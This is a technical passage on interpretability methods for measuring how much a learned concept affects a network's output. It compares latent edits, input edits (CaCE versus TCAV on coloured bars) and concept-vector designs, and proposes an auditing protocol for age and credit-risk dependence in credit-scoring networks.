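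A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. It may also be too high, because the calculation may have included each concept's effect on itself, which is bound to be large at a distance of zero. The p-value of 0.01 for the genres is closer to what the usual two-sided test gives for 36 pairs of concepts than for the 30 that remain when those self-pairs are excluded.

The side effects also depended on the edit method, so a matrix of this kind reflects both the model and the method. Steering along the difference between group averages affected unintended emotions less than steering along probe weights did, but its largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller.

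### Editing the input instead

One way to avoid the dispute over what an edit to z has changed is to edit the input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image and E is the average over images. CaCE is the classifier's average output when the concept is put into every image, minus its average output when the concept is taken out of every image, with everything else unchanged.

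They tested this on images of a single red or green bar. The classifier had to decide whether the bar was horizontal or vertical, and colour was irrelevant to the task. The researchers could recolour any bar exactly, so they knew the true effect of colour. They trained classifiers on datasets with different correlations between colour and orientation. The correlations in the table below are calculated from the percentages, assuming equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars. "Observed difference" compares the average outputs for bars that were originally red and bars that were originally green.

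| Red, horizontal bars | Red, vertical bars | Correlation | CaCE | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a further case, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, a correlation of 0.80. With enough training data, the classifier still ignored colour, and CaCE was zero. Yet it depended a good deal on colour in the 99% and 50% case, where the correlation was only 0.56. This is probably because almost every green bar in that case was vertical, so the classifier could treat green as proof that a bar was vertical. With the 90% and 10% split, a tenth of each class had the other class's usual colour. The amount of training data may also have differed between the two cases. The correlation coefficient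 alone doesn't predict how much a network will depend on an attribute.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV. In the case where recolouring the bars had no effect, TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the strong correlation caused this error. If most red bars in the examples are horizontal, the fitted direction for red will also point partly towards "horizontal". Moving z along it then changes the classification, just as editing age changed the credit belief in network B. Even tiny changes could have produced a score of 1.0, since the score doesn't depend on their size.

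Input edits fit into the formula for edits to z. If changing the input moves the latent representation by Δz, the log-odds ratio for a small change is

(∇o·Δz) / (∇t·Δz)

Editing the input is therefore another way to choose a direction in latent space, and the encoder determines which direction it is. An input change that raised only *a* would raise the credit log-odds by 0.5 in network A and leave them unchanged in network B.

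Amini and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in Spanish. Their program changed a noun's gender or number and then used the sentence's parse to correct the words that must agree with the noun. For example, "El programador talentoso" ("the talented programmer", masculine) became "La programadora talentosa". A native speaker judged 73 of 100 such sentences correct.

The researchers averaged the change in z over many pairs of sentences. They then added this average to z for an unedited sentence and compared the model's predictions for a hidden word with those for the rewritten sentence. For gender, the edit to z closed 59 to 86% of the gap between the predictions for the unedited and rewritten sentences, depending on the type of word. For number, it closed 56 to 70%. A single fixed edit to z can reproduce much, but not all, of the effect of an input edit. The researchers didn't test gradient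 edits, but the same comparison would work for them.

Probes that predict gender from a vector for the whole sentence were over 90% accurate on ordinary sentences but only about 60% accurate once the test set included rewritten sentences. In "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies"), a probe can predict the noun's gender from the mention of giving birth, but that prediction is wrong when the subject is changed to "El hombre" ("The man"). A gradient edit through such a probe would alter what z encodes about the context as well as the noun's gender.

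*CEBaB* (2022) provides pairs of texts for checking explanation methods in this way. It compares the actual change in a model's predictions with the change each method predicts. The methods include TCAV and INLP, and most could not beat a simple baseline.

Input edits can also be difficult, since few attributes are as easy to change as the colour of a bar. When an exact edit is impossible, Goyal and colleagues generate the altered images with another network, which may have learned the same correlations. For the bars with a 99% and 1% split, two versions of this approach estimated the effect at 0.59 and 0.30, when the true value was 0.58. An edited input can also be as unusual as any edited z, for example when a loan applicant's new age conflicts with the rest of the form.

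Rountree, Shah, and colleagues avoid both kinds of edit by changing the network. They add an encoder that gives each concept its own vector, and the network computes its output only from these vectors. A researcher can then replace one concept's vector while holding the others exactly fixed.

They tested it on a task in which one aircraft follows another. Four concepts describe the manoeuvre (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive), and two of them apply at any moment. The researchers swapped concept vectors between inputs and calculated what share of the effect on the output came from the concepts that applied. They call this share ρ, but it is unrelated to Tucker and Shah's measure. The share was 94.5% for the new design. For an earlier design it was 50.0%, the same as if the effect were spread evenly over the four concepts, although that design still recognised the concepts with 91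 to 98% accuracy.

Separate vectors don't necessarily contain separate information. In one set of aircraft networks, mislabelling 10% of the training data reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6% but hardly changed concept accuracy. The method also doesn't address the first half of the question. Rountree and colleagues make claims only about the effect of concept vectors on the output, not about the effect of inputs.

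### A protocol for the credit example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether credit networks depend on age because age and credit risk were correlated in the training data. The most informative test is to train networks on data with known correlations. The auditor can reweight the German credit records so that the correlation between age group and credit risk is 0, 0.3 or 0.6, and train 20 networks at each level. The networks trained at zero correlation show how much the representations of age and credit risk overlap by accident.

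Goyal and colleagues ran two checks that are also worth copying. They measured the effect of the correct label itself, which should be large, and the effect of a random mark that appeared on half the images, which should be near zero and was 0.003. In the credit networks, a coin flip added to each record, with its own prototypes, could serve as the random mark.

Next, the auditor edits age and measures the effect on credit, then edits credit and measures the effect on age, recording log-odds each time. Suppose one network gives ratios of 0.90 and 0.40. Their product, 0.36, is the square of the cosine between the two lines, so the cosine is 0.6, whatever the spacing of the prototypes.

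The auditor then replaces the age edit with random steps of the same length. With 32 numbers in z, the cosine between a random direction and the credit line is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√32, or 0.18. A cosine of 0.6 is 3.4 standard deviations from zero, but 0.2 is barely more than one. Tucker and Shah's averages for networks without the alignment penalty were between 0.13 and 0.23. If ρ was close to the cosine in those networks, a single network could easily produce such a value by chance. An average over 20 networks is stronger evidence, because positive and negative values from random directions would mostly cancel, and the standard error would be about 0.04.

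For this comparison, the auditor should use the change in the credit log-odds rather than the ratio. A random step hardly changes the age belief, so the ratio's denominator would often be almost zero. The auditor should also draw some of the random steps with the covariance of z, because ordinary random steps mostly point in directions in which real applicants hardly differ, which makes them too weak a baseline.

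Repeating the edit with sign steps and covariance-weighted steps shows how much the result depends on the method. If the covariance-weighted edit changes the credit belief but the plain gradient edit doesn't, the two beliefs vary together across applicants even though their directions in z are perpendicular. If only the sign step has an effect, that effect probably comes from how the network happens to spread information over the numbers in z.

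The auditor also needs probes for age and credit that weren't used in the edit, trained on a sample in which the two attributes are independent. Only about 190 of the 1,000 applicants are 25 or under, so a sample with equal numbers in all four combinations of age and credit can contain at most 380 people. Reweighting the applicants keeps everyone in the sample, but it relies heavily on the smallest group. Since probes trained on so few people will vary, the auditor should train several. If the network's credit belief changes and the probes' credit beliefs don't, the network resembles network A. If both change, it resembles network B, or the edit has done damage.

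The result would be good evidence of a learned correlation if the cosine rose with the correlation in the training data, clearly exceeded its values in the networks trained at zero correlation, and came with the pattern of network A. The cosine might not rise at all, since perfectly correlated attributes still led to arbitrary angles in the weather experiment. If it stayed flat, the angle would be a poor measure of the correlation in the data, but the networks could still have learned that correlation through where they place applicants in z.

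An auditor who has only one model and can't retrain it has to rely on the random steps, the different edits and the separate probes. These checks can show that the model's credit prediction depends on age, but not that a correlation in the training data caused the dependence.
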